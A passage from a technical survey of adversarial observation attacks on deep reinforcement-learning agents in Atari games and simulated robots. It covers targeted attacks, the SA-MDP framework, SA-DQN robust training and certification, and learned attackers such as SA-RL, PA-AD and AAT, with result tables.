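To choose a target, Lin and colleagues let the agent play to a certain point, saved the game, took H random actions and used the resulting screen as the target. They then restored the saved game and started the attack. They repeated this from ten points spread over the episode, for values of H from 1 to 120. The procedure avoids hand-picked targets, but it also ensures that some sequence of actions leads to the target, at least when nothing else in the game moves at random. An attacker who wants to cause a particular accident has no guarantee that any sequence of actions will lead to it.

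Random targets may also be close to states the agent would have reached anyway. A paddle that moves up and down at random for a second often ends near where it started, and after a single step almost any two possible screens look alike. Measuring how often the agent reached the target without an attack would show how much the attack increased the success rate.

The 70% figure is even harder to interpret because the paper doesn't fully specify how it measured success. An attack succeeded if the Euclidean distance between the final and target images, divided by a constant based on the image resolution, was at most 1, but the paper specifies neither the constant nor the brightness scale used for this distance. Suppose the images are 84 by 84 pixels with brightness from 0 to 255, and a ball of four pixels, each 100 levels brighter than the background, is in the wrong place. The distance is then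 283. Dividing it by 84, the square root of the number of pixels, gives 3.4, so the attack fails, while dividing it by 7,056, the number of pixels, gives 0.04, so the attack succeeds despite the misplaced ball.

Other researchers have questioned whether an attacker should steer towards a fixed state. Sun and colleagues argue that errors in prediction and control build up over long sequences, and their attack looks only a few moves ahead. The precomputed masks of Hussenot and colleagues remove the need to plan during play. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, object that someone has to specify the target state or policy beforehand. They train a model of the desired behaviour from people's choices between pairs of examples, then perturb the victim's observations so that it behaves that way. They tested the attack on simulated robots rather than Atari games.

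*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) tests its defence with a version of the planning-based enchanting attack adapted to account for the defence's detector.

### Whether stronger agents are harder to fool

Lin and colleagues found DQN agents more vulnerable to the timed attack than A3C agents in most games, with Pong as the exception. A3C generally scores higher than DQN on Atari, so they suggested that a stronger agent may be more robust. They compared this with a finding that more accurate image classifiers tend to be harder to fool.

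A3C's lead doesn't extend to every game, however. Mnih and colleagues published these scores when they introduced A3C in 2016, for games that began from positions taken from human play:

| Game | DQN | A3C |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 764 | 654 |
| Pong | 16.2 | 5.6 |
| Seaquest | 2,794 | 2,355 |
| Qbert | 4,590 | 15,149 |
| Chopper Command | 3,046 | 7,021 |

The A3C column is for the version without a memory network, which matches the four-frame input that Lin and colleagues used. By these scores, DQN was the stronger agent in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Seaquest. Pong therefore supports the suggestion, even though it is the exception to the ranking. But if DQN was more vulnerable in all four other games, Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest contradict the suggestion. This test is rough because Lin and colleagues trained their own agents, whose scores may have differed from these. The Pong result is also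 uncertain, since Huang and colleagues found the opposite.

The timing rule could also affect the ranking. Lin and colleagues compared the agents at equal rates of attack, but c may identify the important frames more reliably for one algorithm than for the other, which would make that algorithm's agent look more vulnerable. A better test of the effect of strength would be to save one agent at several stages of its training and attack each version on the same proportion of frames, chosen at random. The algorithm and network would stay the same, so only the agent's skill would change.

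## Training a DQN agent to withstand small perturbations

A stronger player may not be harder to fool, but researchers can train an agent specifically to resist attacks. In 2017, two pairs of researchers, Kos and Song, and Behzadan and Munir, trained agents on attacked frames, and these agents held up better against FGSM. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), Huan Zhang, Hongge Chen and colleagues used a harder test, a ten-step PGD attack, under which DQN agents trained on attacked frames lost every point in Pong. Their own method starts from a mathematical model of the attack and penalises the network during training whenever a small perturbation could change its choice of action.

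### The worst attacker as a decision problem

A Markov decision process describes a game by its states, its actions, its rewards R, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of each next state, and the discount factor γ. The state-adversarial version, the SA-MDP, adds a set B(s) for every state s, which contains the observations the attacker may show the agent in that state. The attacker ν picks one of them, the agent draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), and the game continues from the true state s. In the Atari experiments, the set contains every picture within the budget:

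B(s) = { ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε }

In the model, the observation is the complete state. This is a simplification for Atari games, and a greater one here because Zhang and colleagues gave their agents single frames instead of stacks of four, and a single frame does not show which way anything is moving.

Once training has finished and the policy π is fixed, the agent's value under the worst possible attacker obeys a version of the Bellman equation:

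Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′) ], with the sums over all actions a and next states s′

This equation takes the minimum over the attacker's pictures where the ordinary one takes the maximum over the agent's actions. One can solve it by setting every Ṽ(s) to zero, computing the right-hand side for every state, and repeating with the new values. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 about 230 passes reduce it to a tenth of its initial size.

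The attacker therefore faces an ordinary decision problem, in which the actions are the pictures in B(s) and the attacker loses a point for every point the agent earns. Such a problem always has a best solution that uses no randomness or memory. An attacker who reuses an old perturbation, as Kos and Song did, saves computation but cannot do more harm than the best attacker who looks only at the current state.

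The recursion works for small games but not for Atari. If the attacker may leave each pixel of an 84 by 84 frame unchanged or raise or lower it by one grey level, the frame has 3⁷⁰⁵⁶ possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

### A game where the best policy earns nothing

Finding a good policy is harder than finding the strongest attacker against a given policy. Zhang and colleagues show this with a game whose three states, S1, S2 and S3, form a circle. In each state, the agent can stay or move to the next. It earns one point for moving from S1 or for staying in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. (The paper's appendix misprints some of the transitions, but its rewards and values fit these rules.) With γ = 0.99, an agent that earns a point at every step has a value of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

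The attacker in this game can make any state look like any other. The table gives the value of four policies under the worst-case attacker.

| Policy | Starting in S1 | Starting in S2 | Starting in S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on in S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Without an attacker, the first policy is the best and is worth 100 from every state. The attacker makes it fail by showing S2 when the game is in S1, so that the agent stays, and S1 when the game is in S2 or S3, so that it moves on. The same method works against any deterministic policy that stays at one picture and moves on at another. Six of the eight deterministic policies do this, and the other two are "always stay" and "always move on".

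The coin-tossing agent ignores the screen, so the attacker has no influence on it. Starting from S1, it has a value of 50, while the best deterministic policy has a value of only 33.67. This cannot happen in an ordinary Markov decision process, where some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one. "Always stay" still beats the coin from S2 and S3, so the paper's theorem is only that no deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin in all three states. An agent that moves on one time in ten, whatever it sees, does better than the coin, with values of about 61, 66 and 63 from S1, S2 and S3.

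No policy is best in every state of this game. To earn 100 from S2 and S3, the agent must stay whenever it sees either one. It must also stay when it sees S1, because the attacker can show S1 at any time. But an agent that always stays earns nothing from S1, where the coin earns 50. A designer has to decide which starting states matter most, or allow policies that remember earlier observations, which the theorem does not cover.

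The example depends on an attacker who can make two states indistinguishable. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most one grey level can do this only if the two screens differ by at most two levels at every pixel. Moving the ball in Pong usually changes some pixels by far more than that, so a suitable policy could tell nearly all the important situations apart despite the attack. These theorems therefore don't explain why standard Atari agents fail. A conference reviewer of *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* asked whether the method would harm an agent whose best policy has to change sharply between neighbouring observations. This should be rare at one grey level, but a larger budget lets the attacker make more pairs of situations indistinguishable.

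### Bounding the loss

The coin is safe because its action probabilities never change. Zhang and colleagues extend this to policies whose probabilities change a little. They measure the change by the total variation distance D, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. It is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists that have no action in common. For every policy,

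largest loss of value ≤ α · (largest D between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ), over all states s and all ŝ in B(s))

with α = 2 · (1 + γ / (1 − γ)²) · (largest absolute reward).

With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the constant α is 19,802. Under the bound, an attacker who shifts the probabilities by only 0.001 could reduce the agent's return by as much as 19.8 out of a possible 100. Another conference reviewer asked whether the term γ / (1 − γ)² could be replaced by γ / (1 − γ), which would reduce α to 200.

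A simple game shows that the smaller constant would not be enough. Suppose an agent earns one point per step until its first mistake, which ends all further reward. If an attacker raises the chance of a mistake at each step from 0 to 0.001, the agent's value falls from 100 to 90.9, a loss of 9.1. The smaller constant would allow a loss of only 0.2. The square is needed because a small risk builds up over many steps, and a single mistake can lose all the reward that would have followed.

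A DQN agent always takes its top action, so D is 0 if the perturbation leaves that action on top and 1 if it doesn't. If no allowed perturbation changes the top action in any state, the bound is 0 and the agent loses nothing. If even one perturbation changes it in one state, the bound rises to 19,802, which is useless because the value cannot fall by more than 200. The theorem therefore provides a goal for training, which is to keep the top action on top throughout B(s), but it can't be used to estimate how well an agent does if it falls slightly short.

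### The SA-DQN penalty

Let a* be the action with the highest Q-value for the clean observation s. For another action a, the difference Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) is that action's lead over a* when the agent sees ŝ. If the lead is positive for any ŝ in B(s), the attacker can change the agent's choice. SA-DQN, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose for DQN, adds this penalty for each observation:

max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c }

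The small positive constant c sets a safety margin. Once the value of a* exceeds that of every other action by at least c at every allowed observation, the penalty stays at −c and no longer affects training.

Suppose the agent's Q-value is 1.32 for "up" and 1.30 for "stay". If the strongest allowed perturbation shifts this gap by 0.03, "stay" ends up 0.01 ahead, and the penalty is 0.01. Training is meant to remove the penalty by making the gap less sensitive to changes in the pixels. Widening the gap can also remove the penalty, but this makes the Q-values less accurate if the two actions are almost equally good.

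The training loss is the ordinary DQN loss plus κ times the penalty, with κ set to 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02. The agent learns its Q-values from clean frames, and perturbed frames enter only through the penalty. Training lasted 6 million frames. The penalty was absent for the first 1.5 million, so the agent learned the basics of the game before it had to withstand perturbations. The perturbation budget then grew from zero to its full size over the next 4 million frames and stayed there for the last half million.

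The reviewer who had questioned the constant pointed out that image classification already had several methods for smoothing a network's output around each input, including one with essentially the same penalty as the version for agents with stochastic policies. For DQN, Zhang and colleagues themselves compare the task to classification with a* as the correct label.

### Searching for the worst perturbation or bounding it

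Computing the penalty requires the worst observation in B(s). Finding it exactly takes too much computation for a deep network, so Zhang and colleagues tried two approximations, one that overestimates the penalty and one that underestimates it.

In the first version, PGD searches for an observation with a high penalty, and training lowers the penalty there. The search may miss a worse observation, so the penalty can look small even though an attacker with a better search could still change the agent's action.

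The second version uses a convex relaxation to compute an upper bound u on the true maximum. The simplest such method tracks intervals. Each pixel can lie within ε of its clean value, which limits each weighted sum in the first layer to an interval, and the method carries these intervals through the remaining layers to the Q-values. The resulting bound is valid but often far above the true maximum.

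For example, suppose two rectifiers receive the same input z, which lies between −1 and 1, and the network subtracts one output from the other. The result is always zero. Interval tracking allows a difference of up to 1 because it treats the outputs separately, and each can range from 0 to 1. A tighter relaxation encloses each rectifier's output between two straight lines, here z/2 from below and (z + 1)/2 from above. The largest possible difference is then (z + 1)/2 − z/2 = 1/2. This is still too high, but the lines preserve some of the information that both outputs depend on the same z.

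Zhang and colleagues combined interval bounds with linear bounds of this kind, because training with interval bounds alone is unstable. A standard agent took about 15 hours to train on one graphics card. An SA-DQN agent took about 40 hours with a gradient search and about 50 with these combined bounds.

The relaxation can also certify an action. If u is zero or less for every other action, none of them can overtake a*, whichever picture in B(s) the attacker chooses, so the certificate also covers future attacks within B(s). An action without a certificate may still be safe, since u can be positive just because the bound is loose.

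### The Atari results of 2020

The test used Pong, Freeway, Bank Heist and Road Runner, and limited perturbations to ε = 1/255, or one grey level. The attacker had the network's weights and perturbed every frame with ten steps of PGD. Zhang and colleagues averaged each score over 50 episodes.

They compared SA-DQN with a standard agent, with an agent trained while an attacker perturbed half the frames, as Behzadan and Munir had done, and with an earlier defence from *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019). That defence trains two networks side by side. The first learns Q-values in the usual way. The second, the student, learns to choose the action with the highest Q-value in the first network, even when the student's own input is under attack. Only the student plays the game. Its scores under attack in the table come from a weaker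 test with four steps of PGD.

| Natural → attacked score | Pong | Freeway | Bank Heist | Road Runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 21 → −21 | 34 → 0 | 1,308 → 56 | 45,534 → 0 |
| Trained on attacked frames | 10.1 → −21 | 25.4 → 0 | 1,126 → 9 | 22,944 → 14 |
| Student of Fischer and colleagues | 19.7 → 18.1 | 32.9 → 32.5 | 239 → 191 | 12,107 → 5,753 |
| SA-DQN (PGD) | 21 → 21 | 33.9 → 23.7 | 1,245 → 1,006 | 34,032 → 20,402 |
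| SA-DQN (convex) | 21 → 21 | 30 → 30 | 1,235 → 1,232 | 44,638 → 44,732 |

The convex version lost practically nothing under attack in any of the four games. (Its slightly higher score under attack in Road Runner is well within the variation between episodes.) This robustness came with a lower score in Freeway without an attack, 30 compared with the standard agent's 34. The version trained with PGD scored almost as high as the standard agent in Freeway without an attack, but lost ten points under attack.

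The student is harder to compare with SA-DQN than the table suggests. Its low scores in Bank Heist are weak evidence about the defence, because Fischer and colleagues' undefended DQN scored only 222 there. In Freeway, where the agents score similarly without an attack, the student kept more points than either version of SA-DQN, but it faced the weaker attack.

The convex version also came with certificates for its actions:

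| | Pong | Freeway | Bank Heist | Road Runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions certified | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.5% |

The version trained with PGD had no certified actions in any game, even in Pong, where the attack did not lower its score. It may be just as robust there, but the relaxation cannot prove it. Training with the relaxation lowers u, which makes the network easier to certify and harder to fool. Fischer and colleagues had already trained certifiable student networks by tracking intervals.

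A high certification rate means little without a high score, since an agent that always takes the same action would have all its actions certified. In Pong, the trained agent also won every point.

### Why training on attacked frames failed

The agent trained on attacked frames did no better under PGD than the standard agent, and it played worse without an attack. Earlier experiments, in 2017, had been encouraging. According to Zhang and colleagues, Behzadan and Munir's agents had improved their Pong score under attack from −21 to −5.

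The difference is partly due to the attack used for testing. Behzadan and Munir, like Kos and Song, tested their agents with FGSM, which can miss weaknesses that PGD finds.

The agent's natural score in Pong fell from 21 to 10.1 for a different reason, probably the way DQN learns. As in the policy induction attack, attacked frames in the replay memory distort the training targets, so the agent learns wrong values for earlier frames too. With half the frames under attack, only about a quarter of the training examples are entirely clean. In the 2017 experiments, agents recovered when the attacker perturbed 40% of the observations but not when it perturbed 80%, so 50% may be close to the most DQN can tolerate.

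A DQN agent also learns poorly from attacked frames. An image classifier that trains on an altered photograph gets the correct label with it, but the agent gets only the reward for its move, which may arrive many frames later and depend on other moves. SA-DQN and the student network both solve this by using the action chosen for the clean frame as the label for the perturbed one.

Fischer and colleagues' comparison is more direct because they applied the same one-step attack while training both an ordinary DQN and their student. The table gives average scores over 15 episodes, and the test attack used four steps of PGD.

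| Natural → attacked score | Freeway | Bank Heist |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, no attack in training | 33.0 → 0 | 222 → 3 |
| DQN, attacked in training | 21.7 → 22.5 | 220 → 45 |
| Student, attacked in training | 32.9 → 32.5 | 239 → 191 |

The student did much better under attack in both games, which supports separating value learning from robustness training. But the ordinary DQN in Freeway kept all of its 22 points, whereas Zhang and colleagues' corresponding agent fell to zero. The four-step attack may have been too weak to expose the DQN's weaknesses. The agent may also have learned to walk up the screen while mostly ignoring the traffic, which would make it mediocre but hard to fool. Simple adversarial training is therefore unreliable, though it sometimes helps.

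### What the certificates leave open

A certificate for changes of one grey level does not cover changes of two. The one-level budget is about four times the smallest that Huang and colleagues used, but only a tenth of what Hussenot and colleagues needed for their masks. It also limits each pixel separately, so B(s) does not include an attack that draws a false ball by changing a few pixels a lot. Zhang and colleagues tested several budgets on simulated robots but only this one on Atari.

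Even within the budget, certificates alone guarantee an episode's score only if every action in the episode has one, because the attacker then cannot change anything. A different random start would need a new check. If n decisions lack a certificate and each could go m ways, finding the lowest possible score would require playing out mⁿ versions of the game. In an episode of 1,000 decisions with two possible actions at each uncertified one, the rate in Bank Heist would leave 2¹⁶, or 65,536, versions to check, and the rate in Road Runner would leave 2⁵²⁵, a number with 159 digits.

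The evidence that the Road Runner agent is robust therefore comes mainly from the PGD test. According to *SA DQN*, the page on which the team published its code, increasing the attack from 10 steps to 50 left the agent's score at 44,678. However, the longer attack may not be much stronger, because the paper usually sets the step size to ε divided by the number of steps. Fifty steps can then change the input no more in total than 10 can, and the change may not even reach the limit of ε.

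The same paper's results on simulated robots show how much the choice of attack can matter. Zhang and colleagues tested their Atari agents only with PGD, but they applied a similar penalty to PPO agents for the robots and tested those with five attacks. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, the convex version scored 3,704 without an attack and 3,698 under an older attack based on a value estimate. The strongest attack, which used a separate Q-network trained to predict the agent's returns, reduced the score to 1,224.

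The Atari evidence is also limited in other ways. The table shows how much results vary between episodes but not between training runs, although the team repeated the training of its robot agents at least 11 times. The Atari agents trained for only six million frames, while most DQN papers use 20 million, and *SA DQN* describes the implementation as mostly a proof of concept. The four games include none of the multi-enemy shooters from 2017, and all the agents learned Q-values.

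The penalty also protects the agent's choice in each frame separately, regardless of which wrong choices would do the most harm later. The 2020 paper gave no explicit algorithm for training a policy against the most damaging attacker in the SA-MDP. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) addresses this by alternately training the agent and a learned attacker.

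## Attackers that learn the most damaging sequence of perturbations

SA-DQN protects each decision separately, and attacks such as FGSM also target decisions one at a time, but an attacker who plans ahead can do more harm. Suppose an agent has a choice of two wrong moves. The first loses a point immediately. The second loses nothing but takes the agent to the edge of a cliff, where another wrong move loses ten points. The agent's Q-values estimate its return if it plays well from the next step on, so the first move has the lower Q-value. An attacker who always aims for the lowest Q-value makes the agent lose two points in two steps, while one who leads it to the cliff makes it lose ten.

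In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang and colleagues trained an attacker to find the most damaging sequence of perturbations. In one example, an agent crosses a grid, gaining one point for reaching the target square and losing one for hitting a trap. The agent looks up its moves in a table, so there is no neural network to exploit, and the attacker can only misreport the agent's position by one square. The attacker still makes the agent run into a trap repeatedly. A policy that remembers earlier observations almost eliminates the damage, so the weakness is in the policy itself.

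### The victim as part of the attacker's game

Once the agent's policy is fixed, finding the worst attacker is an ordinary decision problem, as the SA-MDP recursion shows. The 2021 paper solves this problem with reinforcement learning, in a method that later papers call SA-RL. The attacker becomes a second learning agent with a game of its own:

| | Victim | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Observes | the perturbed picture ŝ | the true state s |
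| Chooses | an action a | a picture ŝ within the budget |
| Earns | r | −r |

The chance that the attacker's game moves from s to s′ is

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a), with the sum over all actions a

The formula combines the victim's choice with the game's response, so to the attacker the victim is just part of the rules.

During training, the attacker's network receives the true observation and outputs a perturbation, which the program clips to the budget. The victim then acts on the perturbed observation, and the attacker receives the negative of the victim's reward. After a batch of steps, PPO adjusts the attacker's network to make the more harmful perturbations more probable. Training requires many games against the victim but no access to its weights or gradients.

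The method worked well on simulated robots. Ant, a four-legged robot, scored 5,687 without an attack and 268 under the strongest earlier attack. SA-RL reduced its score to −872 by making it walk backwards. These robots have small observations, however, with 111 numbers for Ant and 11 or 17 for the other three.

### Why a whole image is hard to learn

In an Atari game with stacked frames, each of the attacker's actions consists of 28,224 numbers. For each action, the attacker gets back only the victim's reward, a single number that may stay at zero for many frames, and has to work out from it which pixels mattered. Learning is especially hard at the start, because an untrained attacker's perturbations are more or less random and hardly affect the victim, so the early games contain few successful attacks to learn from.

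Later papers still describe this method as inefficient. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) attributes the inefficiency to the attacker's actions having as many dimensions as the observation. The problem grows when a defender alternates between training the agent and training its attacker. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that this takes twice as many interactions with the game. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, call it computationally prohibitive for large environments.

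### A director and an actor

In the transition formula, the false picture ŝ affects the game only through π(a | ŝ), the victim's action probabilities, so two pictures that produce the same probabilities do the same harm. An attacker can therefore avoid the problem by planning which actions to cause and calculating the pixels separately.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* divides the work in this way. Its attack, PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), has a "director" that learns by reinforcement learning and an "actor" that computes perturbations from the victim's gradients without learning anything. (This actor has nothing to do with the one in A3C.) At each step of the game:

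1. The director receives the true observation and chooses how to change the victim's behaviour.
2. The actor searches within the budget for a picture that causes this change.
3. The victim acts on the picture, and the game moves on.
4. The director receives the victim's reward with its sign reversed, and learns from it.

Against a DQN agent, the director names a target action â. The actor then tries to maximise that action's lead over the best alternative:

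π(â | ŝ) − max π(a | ŝ), with the maximum over all actions a other than â

Here π is the softmax of the Q-values. An A2C agent draws its actions at random, so the director instead chooses a direction d in which to push the probabilities. d has one number per action, and these numbers add up to zero because the probabilities must still add up to one. With three actions, d = (−1, 1, 0) moves probability from the first action to the second. The actor looks for the picture that moves the probabilities furthest in this direction.

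Atari games have at most 18 actions, so the director chooses among at most 18 targets for a DQN agent or sets at most 18 numbers for an A2C agent, whereas SA-RL has to set 28,224 numbers. From the first step, the actor pushes the victim's action probabilities as far as it can, so even an untrained director does some harm. But the actor needs the victim's weights.

This division of labour works only if the actor can usually cause the action the director chooses. The same paper tested this on a DQN agent for Pong and an image classifier with a similar architecture. With 100 steps of PGD and ε = 0.005, attacks aimed at a random target always succeeded against the DQN agent, but only 15% of the time against the classifier. The paper's explanation is that training a classifier widens the gap between the right label's score and the others, while DQN training is only meant to make the Q-values accurate,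 even if they are nearly equal.

### How far to push

Each allowed perturbation gives the victim a particular set of action probabilities. A set is on the outer boundary if no allowed perturbation moves the probabilities further from the original in the same direction. A theorem shows that at least one worst-case attack uses only sets on this boundary, so the actor moves the probabilities as far as it can.

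The proof changes the probabilities in one state along a straight line and keeps them fixed in every other state. Along that line, the victim's value only rises, only falls or stays the same. An attack that lowers the value but stops short of the boundary can therefore continue to the boundary without becoming weaker.

Suppose the victim has two actions and normally takes the correct one 90% of the time, and the attacker can shift that probability to anywhere between 60% and 95%. The attacker needs to test only the two endpoints. The 95% setting can do more harm, because the normally correct action may lead to a state where the attacker can do serious damage later.

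A second theorem states that a perfect director working with a perfect actor produces the worst possible attack. This guarantee concerns the formulation of the problem, and SA-RL has one too. In practice, the director may settle on a mediocre strategy, and the actor uses FGSM or PGD, which may miss the best picture. For victims that choose at random, the actor also solves a simplified problem. It maximises

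‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖ + λ · cos(π(ŝ) − π(s), d)

which rewards a large change and a change in roughly the right direction, but doesn't enforce the direction exactly.

Two perfectly trained attackers would reduce a victim to the same score, so any real difference between SA-RL and PA-AD means that at least one of them did not find the worst attack. In Ant, SA-RL reduced the victim's score to −872 and PA-AD reduced it to −2,580. In HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, SA-RL did more damage, with −660 against −356. In MountainCar, whose observation has two numbers, SA-RL reached −128, while PA-AD came within a point of the minimum of −200. SA-RL can therefore fail to find the worst attack even when observations are much smaller than images.

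### Standard Atari agents under a learned attack

The main Atari test in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* gave every attack the same ℓ∞ budget within each game. The director trained for 5 million frames against each DQN agent and 10 million against each A2C agent, about as long as the victims had trained. SA-RL trained for the same number of steps. The table gives average scores over 1,000 episodes. The ten-step column shows the lowest score from three attacks. One suppresses the top action, one aims for low Q-values (DQN only), and one changes the action probabilities as much as possible.

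| Victim and game | ε | No attack | FGSM | Best ten-step attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| DQN, Road Runner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| DQN, Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| DQN, Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| DQN, Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 819 | 775 | 1,693 | 256 |
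| DQN, Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 30 | 26 | 202 | 0 |
| A2C, Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 86 | 74 | 353 | 44 |
| A2C, Seaquest | 0.005 | 1,752 | 356 | 46 | 1,752 | 4 |
| A2C, Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | −4 | −11 | 20 | −13 |
| A2C, Alien | 0.001 | 1,615 | 1,062 | 940 | 1,661 | 507 |
| A2C, Tutankham | 0.001 | 258 | 139 | 134 | 260 | 71 |
| A2C, Road Runner | 0.002 | 34,367 | 9,198 | 5,410 | 36,550 | 2,773 |

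Agents score lowest under PA-AD in every row, although its lead for the DQN agent in Seaquest is small enough to be chance. Its actor used a single FGSM step, so its advantage over the ten-step attacks must come from choosing better targets, not from a better search for pixel changes. The gain from planning varies with the game. In Road Runner, PA-AD removed the DQN agent's remaining 5,765 points, while in Freeway it lowered the score by only three points more than plain FGSM did.

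SA-RL did hardly more damage than random noise, which shows that it failed to learn in the time allowed. It might do better with much longer training. In 11 of the 13 rows, the perturbation budget is so small that rounding to 8 bits would erase the perturbation.

### Defended agents under a learned attack

The same team tested other researchers' published SA-DQN and RADIAL agents, which had been trained to resist perturbations. RADIAL, a defence from 2020, adds a penalty based on bounds on the network's outputs. All the attacks now used 30 steps of PGD, each of size ε/10, so the search could change direction and still reach the limit. The PGD column below shows results for the attack that suppresses the top action.

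| Agent and game | ε | No attack | PGD | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN, Road Runner | 1/255 | 46,440 | 40,422 | 38,652 |
| SA-DQN, Bank Heist | 1/255 | 1,237 | 1,235 | 1,237 |
| RADIAL-DQN, Road Runner | 1/255 | 39,102 | 41,824 | 38,214 |
| RADIAL-DQN, Road Runner | 3/255 | 39,102 | 9,808 | 1,366 |
| RADIAL-DQN, Bank Heist | 1/255 | 1,060 | 991 | 999 |
| RADIAL-DQN, Bank Heist | 3/255 | 1,060 | 801 | 397 |
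| RADIAL-A3C, Road Runner | 1/255 | 30,854 | 31,296 | 30,550 |
| RADIAL-A3C, Road Runner | 3/255 | 30,854 | 30,198 | 29,768 |
| RADIAL-A3C, Bank Heist | 1/255 | 847 | 847 | 848 |
| RADIAL-A3C, Bank Heist | 3/255 | 847 | 644 | 620 |

The defences held up well against perturbations of one grey level. However, SA-DQN lost about a sixth of its score in Road Runner, where the ten-step test of 2020 had found no loss. PGD alone caused most of that drop, and the further drop under PA-AD could be chance, since each score is based on 50 episodes. The longer pixel search probably contributed more to the drop than the planning did.

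Planning mattered most for RADIAL-DQN in Road Runner at three grey levels, where PA-AD removed almost all of the score that PGD had left. Results can depend greatly on the choice of attack. In the same test, random noise alone reduced the score to 23,766, while a version of PGD with momentum, aimed at the same goal, left it at 35,598. In Bank Heist, the momentum version was the better of the two and reduced the score to 460, close to PA-AD's 397.

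RADIAL-A3C lost little in Road Runner even at three grey levels, though it started with a lower score than either DQN agent.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* adds that these agents played simplified games. They received one frame instead of four, and SA-DQN could choose from at most six actions. Both changes make robust training easier, so agents in the usual set-up may do worse.

The paper also tested A2C agents in Bank Heist with all four frames and the full set of actions. These are their scores with a budget of one grey level:

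| Training | No attack | Attack on the top action | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,228 | 972 | 1,132 | 436 |
| Against the attack on the top action | 948 | 927 | 940 | 704 |
| With the SA-MDP penalty | 1,029 | 902 | 1,067 | 836 |

PA-AD cut the standard agent's score by nearly two thirds, although the agent had seemed fairly robust when it kept 972 points. The agent in the second row lost only 21 points to the attack it had trained against, but 244 to PA-AD. Its training still helped, since it kept far more points under PA-AD than the standard agent did.

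### An attacker with a memory

He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, also train an attacker to reduce the victim's future reward, but let it use its earlier perturbations when choosing the next one. Their attack, AAT, uses a transformer, a network that weighs the earlier items in a sequence when it produces the next. AAT learns from recordings of attacked games and favours perturbations that did more harm than usual in similar situations. Once trained, it produces each perturbation in one pass. The table gives average scores over ten runs of Breakout, with an ℓ2 budget and full access to the victim.

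| Attack | DQN | A3C | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 356 | 385 | 416 | 427 |
| FGSM | 34 | 35 | 35 | 41 |
| PA-AD | 46 | 54 | 48 | 66 |
| AAT | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

When the attackers had to use a substitute network, AAT still reduced the four agents to between 20 and 28 points, while FGSM left them with 118 to 130. DQN, A3C and TRPO did about equally badly under FGSM, so this test doesn't reproduce the 2017 ranking.

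PA-AD did less harm than FGSM, the reverse of the 2021 result for A2C in Breakout. He et al. attribute this to PA-AD ignoring earlier perturbations. The theory gives a reason to doubt that explanation, because an attacker without memory can do as much damage as any other to a fixed victim that acts only on its current observation. Memory could still matter if perturbed frames remain in the victim's stack, since the attacker then needs a record of what it added to them. Otherwise, AAT probably outperformed PA-AD because it is easier to train, or because PA-AD trained badly in these runs.

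### What a score under attack can prove

A low score under attack proves that the agent is vulnerable, but an agent that scores well may still fail under a different attack. Even a more advanced attack can miss a vulnerability if it is poorly trained. In Freeway, the standard DQN agent kept all 34 points under SA-RL but lost 22 to a single FGSM step.

Finding a strong learned attacker can take a lot of tuning. The PA-AD paper reports tests of 216 combinations of training settings on Walker, a two-legged robot that scores about 4,500 without an attack. Only one SA-RL attacker reduced the score to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it above 4,000. About a fifth of the PA-AD attackers brought it below 2,000. A tester who trained one SA-RL attacker with arbitrary settings would probably have concluded that this undefended robot was safe.

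Trying several kinds of learned attack also helps. Bai and colleagues compared SA-RL, PA-AD and their own attack on robot-arm agents trained with two different defences. Over eight tests, SA-RL and PA-AD each did the most harm in three and the team's own attack in two, often by small margins.

Tests of defended Atari agents do not always include a learned attack. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) scored its DQN agents under ten-step PGD and the 2017 attack of Huang and colleagues, both of which suppress the top action. It also reported the share of actions certified to stay the same under any attack within the budget. For SA-DQN, the certificates from 2020 predicted the results of the later re-test well. In Bank Heist, where they covered nearly every action, no attack noticeably changed the score, while in Road Runner, where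 they covered fewer than half, the agent lost a sixth of its score.

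## Later defences and whether robustness costs performance

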